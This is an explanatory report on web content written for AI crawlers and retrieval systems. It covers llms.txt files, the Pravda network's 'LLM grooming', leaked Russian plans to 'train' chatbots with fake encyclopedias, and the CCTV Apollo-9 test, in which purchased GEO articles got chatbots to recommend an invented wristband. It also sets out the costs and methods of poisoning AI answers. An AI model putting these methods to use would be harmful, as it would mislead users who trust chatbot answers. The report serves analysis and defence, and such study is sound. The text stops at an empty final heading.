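# Web content made for machine readers: its economics, its detection and the signals that might expose it

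## What is web content made for machines, and how do machines read it?

Machine-directed content is web content that a publisher aims at crawlers and retrieval systems and would publish even if no person ever visited. A crawler is a program that automatically fetches web pages for a search index, an archive or an AI model's training set. A retrieval system is software that finds and fetches pages while a chatbot or other AI system is answering a question. Nearly every publisher wants these programs to fetch its pages, but usually as a means to something else. A newspaper that lives on subscriptions and advertising lets Google's crawler in to attract readers, and without readers it would have no reason to publish the article. By contrast, a company that posts product claims for chatbots to repeat can still achieve its aim if no person opens the page.

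The definition depends on why the content was made, so it doesn't match some more familiar categories. Traditional search spam mostly falls outside it, because the spammer stuffs a page with keywords to rank higher in search results but earns nothing until a person clicks. Text written by a language model may also fall outside it, because much of that text is meant to attract human visitors and show them advertisements. Text written by a person can fall within it if it is meant only for machines. The definition's weakness is that an outsider has to infer the motive from the page, the site and the traffic.

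### Four kinds of page

Plain-text documentation is the most innocent case. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's letter *AI Is Part of Your Online Audience* describes a startup that has just released a software library. Existing models weren't trained on the library's documentation, so they won't recommend the library or write correct code with it. The startup therefore has good reason to write documentation for them. People like short pages with illustrations, whereas a language model copes well with one long, dense file that lists every function with an example or two. Some firms already publish documentation for models. Stripe, a payments company, offers a stripped-down copy of each documentation page at the same address with ".md" added, according to Search Engine Land's *Why LLM-only pages aren't the answer to AI search*. Stripe also keeps an llms.txt file, a format that Jeremy Howard proposed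 for telling language models where a site's useful pages are.

Promoters use much the same tools. Some sites keep a parallel version of their pages in a directory named "/ai/", and Dell publishes a data feed of specifications, prices and availability. Such material may be true or false, and Ng expects the spammers who now promote products through search engines to target language models as well.

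Propaganda has drawn more alarm than any other kind of web content made for machines. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of items. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an investigation by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, judges that these items are "almost certainly" meant to shape language models' answers. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb or retrieve it.

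Site owners can also use decoys, which steer unwelcome crawlers into a maze of worthless generated pages that link to one another and that human visitors never come across. The owner benefits by wasting the crawler's time and computing power. Although decoys are designed to deceive crawlers, their owners don't want to mislead any reader. A propaganda site does, even if it consists largely of accurate reports, because it may choose them to mislead. Knowing that a publisher wrote a page for machines is therefore little help in deciding whether to believe it. A filter that removed all pages written for machines would remove Stripe's documentation along with the propaganda.

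### The training route

If Ng's startup puts its documentation on a new website, the documentation can reach a model's answers by two routes, and training is the slower one.

A crawler first has to learn that the page exists. It can follow a link from a page it has already fetched, or use the site's sitemap, a file that lists the site's addresses for crawlers. Another file, robots.txt, holds instructions on which pages bots may and may not fetch, as Cloudflare Radar's *Glossary* defines it, and sometimes gives the sitemap's location. (Cloudflare runs a network that stands between websites and their visitors; Radar is its public statistics service.) Bots can ignore these instructions. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear class robots.txt among "voluntary standards" in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a report from Cloudflare, which sells tools for enforcing the instructions. A publisher who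 wants machine readers will allow all bots in robots.txt and keep a long, current sitemap. DFRLab attributes part of the Pravda network's presence in web archives to how the network set up these two files.

The crawler then fetches the page and stores it. Common Crawl, a public archive that many AI developers use, releases a new crawl every month, each with roughly two billion items. An archived page may never reach a model, because developers usually remove duplicates, discard pages that fail their filters and score the rest for quality. Meta does all three before training. If the startup's page survives, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting similar text. The weights contain no separate entry for the page that could be looked up or deleted.

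This route is slow. Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that DFRLab probed for its 2026 investigation, has a training cutoff of December 2023, so it can't contain anything published after that date. Material that does get into a model tends to stay there. DFRLab considers full retraining, which is very expensive, the only fix for harmful material in the weights. That is a little too strong, since a developer can also train the finished model further or filter its answers, but neither step reliably removes what the model has absorbed.

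### The retrieval route

The other route can work as soon as a search engine has picked up the page. A developer asks a chatbot how to resize images with the startup's library. The AI system turns the question into one or more search queries and sends them to an index, a stored and sorted record of pages that a crawler fetched earlier. The index returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short extract that indicates what the page contains. The system chooses some of these pages to fetch, strips out menus and styling, and adds the remaining text to the model's input alongside the question. The model writes its answer from that material, perhaps with a link to the source.

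The startup's page can drop out at any of these points. It may be missing from the index or rank too low, its snippet may look unpromising, or the model may not use the passage. Some systems answer from snippets without opening the page, so they can miss a good page that has a poor snippet. A single answer can also take a lot of searching and reading. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Sandi Besen of IBM Research says a research agent runs about 20 searches for a single request, and an essay in Search Engine Journal puts a chatbot's reading for one question at 30 or 40 pages.

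Retrieval is also easier to undo. An operator who finds that a site is adding false claims to answers can block the domain, and the next answer won't use it.

Most leading AI companies run separate crawlers for search and for training, so a site owner can admit one and refuse the other. Google's main crawler serves both purposes, which Weiss and colleagues criticize. Training accounted for the largest share of AI crawling on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, at 47.6%, followed by mixed-purpose crawlers at 38.9%, search at 8.3% and fetches on a user's behalf at 3.7%. These figures come from TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare Radar data.

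### Pages that arrive empty

Both routes can fail when a page relies on JavaScript to load its text. A web server may send an article as HTML, the markup language of web pages, with the words already in it. Or it may send a nearly blank HTML page with a JavaScript program that the visitor's browser runs to fetch and display the words. A person sees the same article either way, but a crawler that does not run JavaScript gets only the nearly blank page.

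Google's search crawler runs JavaScript, but Common Crawl's does not, so Common Crawl has missed articles from one influence operation. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that spreads state media under other names, uses JavaScript to build the articles on its sites. DFRLab checked several of the pages in Common Crawl and found no article text in any of them. Paid press releases on Glassbridge domains were in ordinary HTML, and Common Crawl captured them in full. Llama could complete one of them, about a Chinese television documentary on the Iraq War, almost word for word.

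In a text copy of Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* from October 2026, the share of page requests that come from bots appears as "00.0%". This is apparently a placeholder that a script replaces with the real figure once a browser has loaded the page.

### How much of the reading bots do

Bots made up 57.5% of web traffic in the summer of 2026, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published in Fortune. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had announced in early June that bots had overtaken people, well ahead of his own forecast. On 30 September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) still put the automated share at more than half.

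The number covers only requests for HTML pages, which is what Cloudflare Radar counts by default. It leaves out images, scripts, fonts and API calls, the requests for data that programs send to one another. Cloudflare gives each request a bot score and treats scores from 1 to 29 as likely automated and scores of 30 or more as likely human. When all requests are counted, bots made 35.5% of the total in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's calculation from the same service. This share is lower because a browser that shows somebody an article also fetches its images, scripts and fonts, while a crawler collecting text can fetch the HTML alone. The two shares are consistent if a human page view sets off about two and a half times as many requests as a bot's, ignoring traffic that belongs to no page. The HTML figure is the better measure of how much web page reading is done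 by bots, but it does not support the claim by Weiss and colleagues that more than half of all internet traffic is non-human.

The figure also covers only the part of the web behind Cloudflare's network, somewhat more than a fifth. The French company Thales, which measures something different, put bots at 53% in its 2026 report and says they overtook people in 2023. Even in Cloudflare's own data, June was probably not the first time bots overtook people. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* reports that non-AI bots already made more HTML requests than people at the start of 2025. AI bots averaged only 4.2% of HTML requests that year.

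The data may not always separate bots from people correctly. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Prince called it "a bit messy". Osmonbekov notes that agents that use a browser as a person would can pass for people, which lowers the measured bot share. The bot share of all requests jumped by about two percentage points on 24 September 2026, on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies traffic, which seems the most likely explanation.

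By Cloudflare's count of page requests, a publisher who writes for machines is writing for the larger part of the audience. But machines' share of requests measures only reading, so it cannot be used to estimate how many pages are written for machines. It also does not show that people have lost interest in the web, since one person's question can set off 20 searches.

### Where formatting ends and deception begins

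With so many machine readers, it makes sense to send them something plainer than a page full of menus, banners and scripts. Doing so seems to break an old web rule against cloaking, which means deceptively serving crawlers different content from what people see. Search engines punish sites that do it.

The Search Engine Journal essay, whose author worked on search quality and webspam at Google for about six years, explains the rule by the crawler's former job, which was to fetch a page and find out what a person would see after clicking on the result. If the server gave the crawler a page about holidays but gave the person a shop selling counterfeit medicines, the search engine had sent its user to the wrong place. On the essay's reading of Google's definition, a site broke the rule only if it intended to manipulate rankings and mislead people, so it could present the same substance differently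 to crawlers and people.

An answer engine upsets this arrangement because its user may never open the page. The essay concludes that most of the taboo disappears once the crawler no longer stands in for a person, but that deception is still unacceptable. That principle seems right. A plain-text copy with the same facts changes only the formatting. Cloudflare openly provides such copies, and Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* tracks how much smaller a response becomes when bots get markdown, a lightly marked-up plain text, instead of HTML. Ng mentions job applicants who praise themselves on their résumés in type too faint for a human to see, so that screening software will pick it up. That is deceptive because they tell the software something they would not show the person using it.

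Enforcement is difficult. An inspector could test for old-style cloaking by requesting a page twice, once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser, and comparing the results. That test doesn't work if a page has no human version, and publishers have some reason to make such pages. According to Search Engine Land, Malte Landwehr of the firm Peec AI tested five websites with machine-only files, using prompts written to bring up those files, and collected nearly 18,000 citations in AI answers. Six of the citations were to llms.txt files. Sites with markdown copies received more than 3,500 citations, none of them to the copies. Pages under "/ai/" received 16% of the citations at one site and 0.5% at another, and the first site had put far more information there than anywhere else. One brand's data file received 85 of about 1,800 citations, and it too contained facts that appeared nowhere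 else on the site.

Faithful copies, the harmless case, therefore received almost no citations, while facts available only to machines were cited. Those facts may well be true, but if they are false, customers and journalists are unlikely to see them and object. John Mueller of Google has asked why an AI system would want "a page that no user sees". He was questioning whether such pages are useful, but the question also applies to whether they can be trusted.

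Decoys only partly fit the rule. They show a crawler content that people don't see, in order to deceive it, but they aren't meant to raise a ranking or mislead people. A decoy would mislead people only if its false text got past a developer's filters and appeared in an answer someone received.

### Three signs of credibility

If neither a page's format nor its audience shows whether to believe it, a search engine or AI company needs other evidence. Observable facts about a page or site that provide this evidence are called credibility signals. Human engagement (visits, clicks, reading time and comments) suggests that people found the page worth their attention. Backlinks, which are links from other sites, suggest that other publishers thought it worth linking to. Provenance is evidence of who published the page, when, and whether anyone has altered it since, so readers can hold someone responsible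 for it.

Each of these signals can distinguish honest publishers from forgers only if it is easier or cheaper for honest publishers to produce. A signal is also of little use if honest publishers can't produce it. Stripe's plain-text files, for example, have very little human engagement to show because hardly anyone has a reason to open them.

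## Who publishes for machines, and how?

The Pravda network is the best-documented operation that appears to publish for machines, and it grew out of a local news business. In 2011 Yevgeny Shevchenko helped create Crimea News, a site that gathered other outlets' stories. His IT company, TigerWeb, appeared in 2013, and similar sites for Russian and Ukrainian towns followed. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* reconstructs this history from web archives and domain records. The evidence includes TigerWeb's logo on archived pages, shared server addresses, and a Google AdSense code used by both TigerWeb's website and fourteen news sites. AdSense pays site owners to show advertisements, so the owners of the early sites presumably wanted human visitors.

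VIGINUM, the French agency that watches for foreign digital interference, exposed the operation in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) lists 193 sites on the same infrastructure. Of these, 147 covered Russian and Ukrainian localities, often with harmless news of sports and festivals. Another 41 appeared after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and addressed Russian speakers in Ukrainian cities. The other five, which began publishing in the summer of 2023, had "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their names and addressed readers in Western countries that supported Ukraine. These five grew into what researchers now call the Pravda network.

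The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. In August 2026 Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation and the firm Molfar Intelligence again tied TigerWeb and Shevchenko to the network's infrastructure, as LB.ua's *ЦПД* (2026) reported.

### How Pravda makes and places its articles

The sites carry no original reporting. Software copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translates them and publishes them around the clock. Nobody seems to check the results. One French article copied from the news agency TASS called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "the Column".

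TASS was the most-used source in April 2025, with 136,000 articles, followed by the state news agency RIA Novosti with 99,000, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*. The top five Russian outlets together supplied about 437,000 of 3.7 million articles, or 12%, so most of the material came from a long list of smaller sources, many of them Telegram channels. A single French-language channel, supposedly run by a Russian special-forces soldier, supplied 53,600 articles, almost as many as the state broadcaster RT. Maldita.es' *History of the expansion of the Russian Pravda network in Spain* (2025) found that almost 60% of posts on the network's sites for Spain link to Telegram channels. The copying also gets reports from RT and other banned outlets past EU sanctions, a use unrelated to AI.

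In February 2026, for example, the website of a Belgian radio station that normally covers entertainment carried a short article claiming that President Zelenskyy had called the situation at the front "catastrophic" in a phone call with Belgium's prime minister. On 3 February, nine Telegram channels and twenty Pravda sites repeated the story, mostly in French and English but also in nine other languages. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found no other Belgian or Ukrainian coverage and no government statement, and concluded that the call probably never took place. A program that counted sites would have found twenty reports of the call, all with the same origin.

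The network does best in searches with little competition. VIGINUM found that its French site didn't rank near the top of search results for broad phrases such as "France Ukraine", but came first on Google for "leader palestine syndicate". Researchers call a search phrase for which little or no reliable content exists a data void. Breaking news creates data voids for a few hours, and the network publishes more when news breaks. The sites for Spain published most on 28 April 2025, the day of the country's blackout. Tags in the pages' code also direct search engines to versions in other languages.

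Links to Pravda articles have spread to better-regarded sites too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counts 1,907 links on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. VIGINUM had traced an early case to a user who added two Pravda articles to a day-old French entry on a naval operation in the Red Sea. The count alone can't show whether the network's operators or ordinary editors added the rest.

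### How large the network is

Published figures for the network's size differ widely, mainly because researchers have counted different things at different times. The latest come from CheckFirst, a Finnish company that collects the network's articles. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) describes how the company rebuilt its archive and recovered articles it had missed. An often-quoted earlier estimate comes from the American Sunlight Project, an American group that studies disinformation, in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025).

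| Date | Source | Sites | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | VIGINUM | 193 in the whole infrastructure, including 5 Pravda sites | 152,464 from the 5 Pravda sites in under three months of 2023 |
| February 2025 | DFRLab | 140 subdomains for more than 83 countries and regions | No count |
| February 2025 | American Sunlight Project | 97 distinct sites on 182 domains and subdomains | More than 3.6 million a year, an estimate |
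| April 2025 | DFRLab | No total | More than 3.7 million collected so far |
| April 2026 | DFRLab | More than 150, in more than 80 languages | No count |
| 28 October 2026 | Nelly P. | 88, in 47 languages | 15,046,455 since June 2023 |

The network gave separate subdomains (named parts of a larger domain) to countries, languages, organizations such as NATO and politicians such as Emmanuel Macron. Its operators have moved sites between addresses several times and left the old addresses redirecting to the new ones. This may explain why DFRLab's count of websites in 2026 is so much higher than CheckFirst's. The figure of more than 80 languages looks doubtful. DFRLab may have counted target countries as languages, since its earlier count of countries and regions was about the same.

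The American Sunlight Project based its estimate on ten randomly chosen sites, which published a total of 2,134 articles in 48 hours, and scaled this up to 97 sites and a full year. A single Serbian-language site published more than half of those articles, so a different sample could have given a very different estimate. The group expected its estimate to be too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, such as the one for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

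Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) presented the estimate as the number of articles actually published in 2024. But CheckFirst's archive holds 6.8 million articles from 2025 and 5.2 million from 2026, which leaves about 3.0 million from June 2023 to the end of 2024. The estimate was therefore too high for 2024 and much too low for 2025.

The same archive casts doubt on whether the network is still growing, as Nelly P. writes. CheckFirst's total has more than doubled from about 7 million, but some of that increase is older articles it had missed. The network published an average of about 18,600 articles a day in 2025 and about 17,300 a day in 2026 up to late October. Its output seems to have levelled off at a very high level.

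Researchers infer from the way the sites work that the operators are publishing for machines. The American Sunlight Project points to the lack of a search function, the poor formatting and the unreliable scrolling, which would put off a human reader. It adds that the operators may instead want to saturate the web, or may hope that people will believe a claim they see in many places.

Low traffic supports the idea of a machine audience. The five original sites together had about 154,000 visits in November 2023, or roughly three per article if they were still publishing at their summer rate. But the network also runs channels on Telegram and the Russian social network VK, and one of its older sites introduced two named editors in 2024. This suggests that the operators want human readers too. With software doing the copying and translating, they can publish for both audiences.

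### Imitation encyclopedias

Documents leaked from another Russian operation explicitly state the aim of influencing AI. The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow company under US, British and EU sanctions for its part in Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, examined 73 of the agency's files, dating from May 2023 to April 2026. They include a plan called Project 2026 for a network of reference sites, news outlets and sham think tanks to shape what people and chatbots learn about politics.

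The files are probably genuine. Most lack the agency's logo, but European officials and researchers recognized their content and style from earlier leaks. Bloomberg also checked historical internet records for 42 websites shown in screenshots of the operation's publishing system and found that all of them had existed, almost all at the same Russian server address.

The German project is the largest and the hardest to verify. According to a planning document dated 15 January 2026, the agency had created 200,000 web pages. It also aimed to edit 100 articles a month for search engines and to "train" six AI platforms a month with the edited articles. An outside agency can't adjust the weights of a company's model, so "train" probably means getting the platforms to read the articles. The figure of 200,000 pages is the agency's own claim, and it is hard to check because the document doesn't name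 the websites. A contractor also has reason to exaggerate its own work.

If the articles do exist, the agency can have edited only a small share of them. At 100 a month, editing them all would take more than 160 years. The rest may serve as cover, making the altered articles look like part of a real encyclopedia.

The agency's plan for Armenia shows how that could work. A proposal dated 14 April 2026, less than two months before the country's election, describes a copy of Wikipedia. Its editors would track which pages drew the most readers and insert their own narratives there. One page would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. The agency hoped for 5,000 visitors a day within three months, so the site was meant for people as well as chatbots.

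Bloomberg found three sites that resemble this plan. All three dated from January and contained Russian-language Wikipedia pages about Armenia. One page, on the Armenian diaspora, no longer mentioned the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and the host of one site had an office there. News sites run by a group that works with the SDA credited that site for images available elsewhere, which made it look like a source others relied on. The evidence that the SDA built the three sites is strong but circumstantial, and the sites are older than the proposal. Their hosting provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after the prime minister, whom Russian operators had targeted, decisively won the election.

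The "World Center for Strategic Studies", a sham think tank from the plans, was also online. It rewrites articles from established journals to suit the Kremlin. It summarized a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and added a conclusion, absent from the paper, about a European political and economic crisis.

Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubts that such copies can last, because they lack the editors to keep them current. The lack of editors is a serious obstacle to attracting people, but it matters less for the training route, since a crawler can collect an outdated copy as easily as a current one.

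### An Israeli contract

A US government filing documents Israel's effort to influence chatbots. Clock Tower X, a firm led by former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered in September 2025 under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires firms to disclose certain work for foreign governments. The filing covers a $6 million contract for work on Israel's behalf, arranged through the advertising group Havas. Much of that work was social media content for young people, but it also included websites and other content intended to produce "GPT framing" in conversations with chatbots. The contract is good evidence of what the client ordered, but not of whether any chatbot's answers changed.

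### The Apollo-9 test

Companies can buy a similar service called generative engine optimization (GEO), which shapes and places content, honestly or dishonestly, so that AI systems use or cite it. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, commissioned a test of dishonest GEO for its annual consumer-rights show on 15 March 2026. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* reproduces the broadcaster's account.

An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site and made up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9. The program turned the made-up details into more than ten promotional articles, with fictitious customer feedback and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry. It then published two of the articles on accounts the insider had prepared.

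Two hours later the insider asked a chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. The chatbot, drawing on an article published that morning, described the wristband's health monitoring, repeated the invented claims of "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life", and recommended it for older people and health enthusiasts.

The insider then had the program publish eleven more articles over three days. Eight posed as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a user's review. This time the insider asked for health wristband recommendations without naming a product, and two AI models put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

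The second result is more worrying. Nobody else had written about the Apollo-9, so a search for it by name could find only the insider's articles. A general question about wristbands should have brought up plenty of material on real products, but the invented wristband still made the list. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, combines the two stages and reports that both models recommended the wristband within hours.

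The test was a staged demonstration, and CCTV didn't name the models in its account or say how many the insider tried. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, describes the broadcast as part of a coordinated state campaign against "AI poisoning", so CCTV had a reason to want a dramatic result. However, the next day a creator on the video site Bilibili fooled AI models in the same way with a different invented product.

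Cheng reports that ByteDance said such systems had not affected its chatbot, Doubao, while Alibaba said that similar technologies had not affected the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement could be true even if Qwen had recommended the wristband, because a model that retrieves false pages can reason normally from them and still give a false answer.

One seller of these services told CCTV's reporters that his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and had to keep publishing because the AI systems changed every week. The operator of the Liqing system, identified only as Li, said that businesses all wanted their competitors to stop "poisoning" while they carried on themselves. He added that the same methods could be used to smear a rival. Li also described websites that had made little profit and now published hundreds of paid articles a day.

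### Company pages that only machines read

Many ordinary companies publish for machines without making anything up, but they may gain little from it. In Malte Landwehr's tests, chatbots almost never cited llms.txt files or plain-text copies. Some of his prompts quoted more than twenty words to bring up a particular source, so everyday questions would probably produce even fewer citations. The few llms.txt files that the chatbots did cite had useful information about programming interfaces, and none were stuffed with keywords.

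SE Ranking, a company that sells search-optimization tools, reached a similar result in a larger study. It examined 300,000 domains and found llms.txt files on about 10% of them, as Search Engine Land reports. It then built a statistical model to predict how often AI systems cited each domain. The model became more accurate when the researchers left out whether the site had an llms.txt file. This kind of comparison can't rule out a benefit for particular sites, but it would probably have revealed a large general advantage.

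Google has said it doesn't support llms.txt and has no plans to. John Mueller of Google compared the format to the keywords meta tag, a hidden list of search terms that site owners once put in their pages' code and search engines came to ignore. He also said site owners could see from their server logs that AI services didn't request the file. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity publish llms.txt files for their own documentation, but none has announced that its crawlers read other sites' files.

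These companies also have a use for the format that citation counts don't measure. A programmer can load the file into an AI assistant and ask it to write code from the documentation. The assistant may then write better code without citing anything, which would give Ng's startup with the new software library what it wanted. The case for a separate machine version is much weaker for a shop or a hotel, because its customers are unlikely to load its files into an assistant.

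### Decoys for unwelcome crawlers

Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth is a maze of decoy pages that site owners can switch on. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that ignores a site's instructions, it can add hidden links that lead to pages a language model wrote in advance.

Besides wasting a crawler's time, the maze helps Cloudflare identify bots. In its March 2025 announcement, the company reasoned that no real person would follow four links into a maze of generated text. A visitor that does so is almost certainly a program, and Cloudflare can use what it learns about that visitor to recognize similar crawlers on other sites.

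Cloudflare chose to fill the pages with real scientific facts unrelated to the protected site, because it didn't want to add misinformation to the web. In contrast, the developer of Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025, built a maze that can feed crawlers statistically generated nonsense, in the hope of damaging any model trained on it.

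## What does it cost, and how does it pay without readers?

A page funded by advertising earns money only when people open it. Suppose advertisers pay a site $10 per thousand visits. The site then needs 52,000 visits to recover $520 spent on a page, and search engines have become a poorer source of visits. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study which found that people clicked on an ordinary Google result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time, according to *Making AI search smarter*, a Cloudflare post by Conroy. Even if every click on an ordinary result went to the same page, getting 52,000 visits would take 650,000 searches with summaries, or about 347,000 without them.

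The money for machine-directed content comes from whoever gains when an AI system's answer changes. For example, a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its product either writes the pages itself or pays an agency to write them. The customer may then buy the product from a shop unconnected to those pages. 古 describes an international logistics company that first noticed GEO when a customer asking for a quote said, "I found you by asking AI." Such an answer could lead to a shipping contract even if nobody visited the page behind it.

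### A break-even rule

A publisher who wants to make a profit this way should publish when

A page made for machine readers is worth producing when (relevant queries) × (chance that the page shapes the answer) × (value of a shaped answer) > (costs of writing, hosting and placement) + (expected penalty).

Relevant queries are the questions people ask AI systems during the page's useful life that the page could help answer. A page shapes an answer only if the answer would have been different without it. If a chatbot would have recommended the product anyway, the page adds nothing, although an agency will probably count the mention as a success. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss, such as a fine, a ban from search results or a damaged reputation.

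Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that one Chinese agency quoted 3,600 yuan ($522) a quarter to promote a client for a single keyword, and promised that the client's name would appear in several AI models' recommendations within seven working days. Suppose a shaped answer is worth $0.50, because one in every hundred leads to a sale with a $50 profit, and the articles shape 31% of relevant answers. A client paying about $520 then needs 1,040 shaped answers to break even, which takes about 3,355 queries in the quarter, or 37 a day. Neither assumption is based on market data.

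The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Case | Shaped answers needed | Queries needed in 90 days | Queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,040 | 3,355 | 37 |
| One sale per 1,000 shaped answers, so each is worth $0.05 | 10,400 | 33,548 | 373 |
| Five equal competitors split the 31% between them | 1,040 | 16,774 | 186 |
| A 10% chance of losing $5,000 | 2,040 | 6,581 | 73 |

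The client can lose most of its money if queries are rare. If people ask about the subject only five times a day, the client gets about 140 shaped answers in the quarter, worth $70 in total. To break even, each answer would have to be worth about $3.70. An answer could plausibly be worth that much to a freight company or a law firm, but not to a maker of phone cases.

The value of a shaped answer is the hardest of these numbers to find. In KrASIA's *How much does it cost to get your product mentioned*, an article about Chinese GEO agencies, Bocha AI chief executive Liu Xun estimates that an AI app with a million daily users might receive 10,000 queries that touch on a large brand, but that "actual conversions are tiny". A large brand would therefore easily find 37 queries a day, but it could still lose money on them.

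Buyers of traditional search optimization could check their ranking, traffic and sales. GEO buyers have much less evidence of results, because the answer can change with the model, the wording of the question or the user's account. The KrASIA article describes a campaign by Chen Mo, who runs a GEO agency. The client always appeared in Chen's test queries, but saw competitors when it ran the same test on another device. Chen has since scaled back that side of the business. 古 concludes that sellers promise a guaranteed appearance but are selling a probability that nobody has properly tested.

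The expected penalty is probably small for most of these publishers. Google used to punish sites that it caught manipulating its rankings, whereas an answer engine generally ignores a weak page, according to the Search Engine Journal essay. A failed attempt costs only what the publisher spent on it. The penalties for deceptive GEO under Chinese law are unsettled, according to Zhao Binghao, a professor quoted in a machine-written digest of a Caixin Global article. A fine or a ban would also matter less to an agency that publishes on disposable accounts than to a well-known brand.

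### What the work costs

Generating the text costs almost nothing. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and a thousand English words come to roughly 1,300 tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens for a small model's output, a thousand-word article costs about a tenth of a cent. At an assumed $25 for a leading model, it costs about three cents. The tokens in the instructions add a little more. Hiring a person to check the result would also add to the cost, but many of these publishers don't seem to do that.

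Getting an article onto a site that AI systems read costs far more than generating it. Agencies that use deceptive methods fill small websites and personal media accounts with articles that cost from a dozen to several dozen yuan each, according to *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* (宋 and 王, 2026). That is roughly $2 to $10, or at least fifty times the cost of generating the text with a leading model.

These prices leave room for profit. KrASIA reports that agencies typically place 40 to 50 articles before results appear. At an assumed 30 yuan each, 45 articles would cost 1,350 yuan (about $196), well under half of the quarterly fee in the example. A client who did the work without an agency would need about 14 relevant queries a day to break even. But the agency may have to replace the articles several times in a quarter, because a change to a model can erase a campaign's results overnight.

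Prices for clients vary enormously. 古 found packages from 9.9 yuan to several thousand, while 宋 and 王 put the price of a place in a chatbot's answer at about 2,000 yuan. KrASIA reported that agencies in 2025 were charging between several thousand and 100,000 yuan, usually per keyword or question. Part of this range must reflect differences in what clients get. At the usual placement prices, 9.9 yuan would buy about one article at most, so a package at that price is probably software, a trial or a fraud.

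Listed companies pay about 50,000 yuan ($7,200) a quarter for a more specialized service, according to the Caixin Global digest. Before an earnings release, the company, its public-relations firm and the GEO agency work out what investors are likely to ask. The agency checks how AI systems answer those questions, then places articles that support the company's preferred account. Agencies guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see that account, though nobody can verify this without seeing other people's answers. The high price still makes sense under the break-even rule. If a thousand investors ask and 85% see the preferred account, each of those answers has to be worth only about $8.50 to the company.

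Estimates of the whole market are much less reliable than these prices. iiMedia Research, a Chinese market research firm, put global spending on GEO at $11.3 billion in 2025 and forecast $29.2 billion for 2026 and $266.3 billion for 2030, as Lv reports. For China alone, it estimated spending at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025 and forecast 94.2 billion yuan for 2026. Another firm, Global Info Research, expects a global market of $7.3 billion in 2031, according to Caixin Global. iiMedia's 2025 estimate is higher than that, and its 2030 forecast is 36 times as high.

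The two firms are presumably counting different things, but iiMedia's figure for China looks too high for agency fees alone. In 2025 a marketing director guessed that China had 500 to 1,000 GEO providers, according to the 36Kr article translated by KrASIA. They would have needed average sales of 35 to 70 million yuan to reach 34.9 billion yuan, yet many packages sell for a few thousand. Neither firm's total, as reported, separates honest work from deception.

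### Why obscure subjects are cheap to capture

A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its phone has to compete with thousands of reviews, shops and news articles. But when hardly anyone has written about a subject, a few pages may be all the search system can find. An expert named Xiao says in The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) that AI systems are easy to mislead on subjects like this.

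Few people ask about obscure subjects, which limits the value of shaping the answers. Suppose that people ask about one such subject twice a week, or 26 times a quarter, and that a page shapes 90% of the answers. At $0.50 each, those answers are worth $11.70. That wouldn't come close to covering a $520 subscription, but it would be a good return on an article that cost three cents to generate and ran on a site the publisher already owned. The publisher can do the same for thousands of other subjects. The low cost of text therefore matters most in data voids, where a publisher doesn't need expensive placement.

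False claims about obscure subjects may also last longer. After a prime-time broadcast on national television exposed the invented Apollo-9 wristband, most chatbots began telling users that it wasn't a real product, although some still recommended it the next day, The Star reports. An invented claim about a small firm or a provincial politician is unlikely to get nearly as much attention.

### Why governments pay without measuring the return

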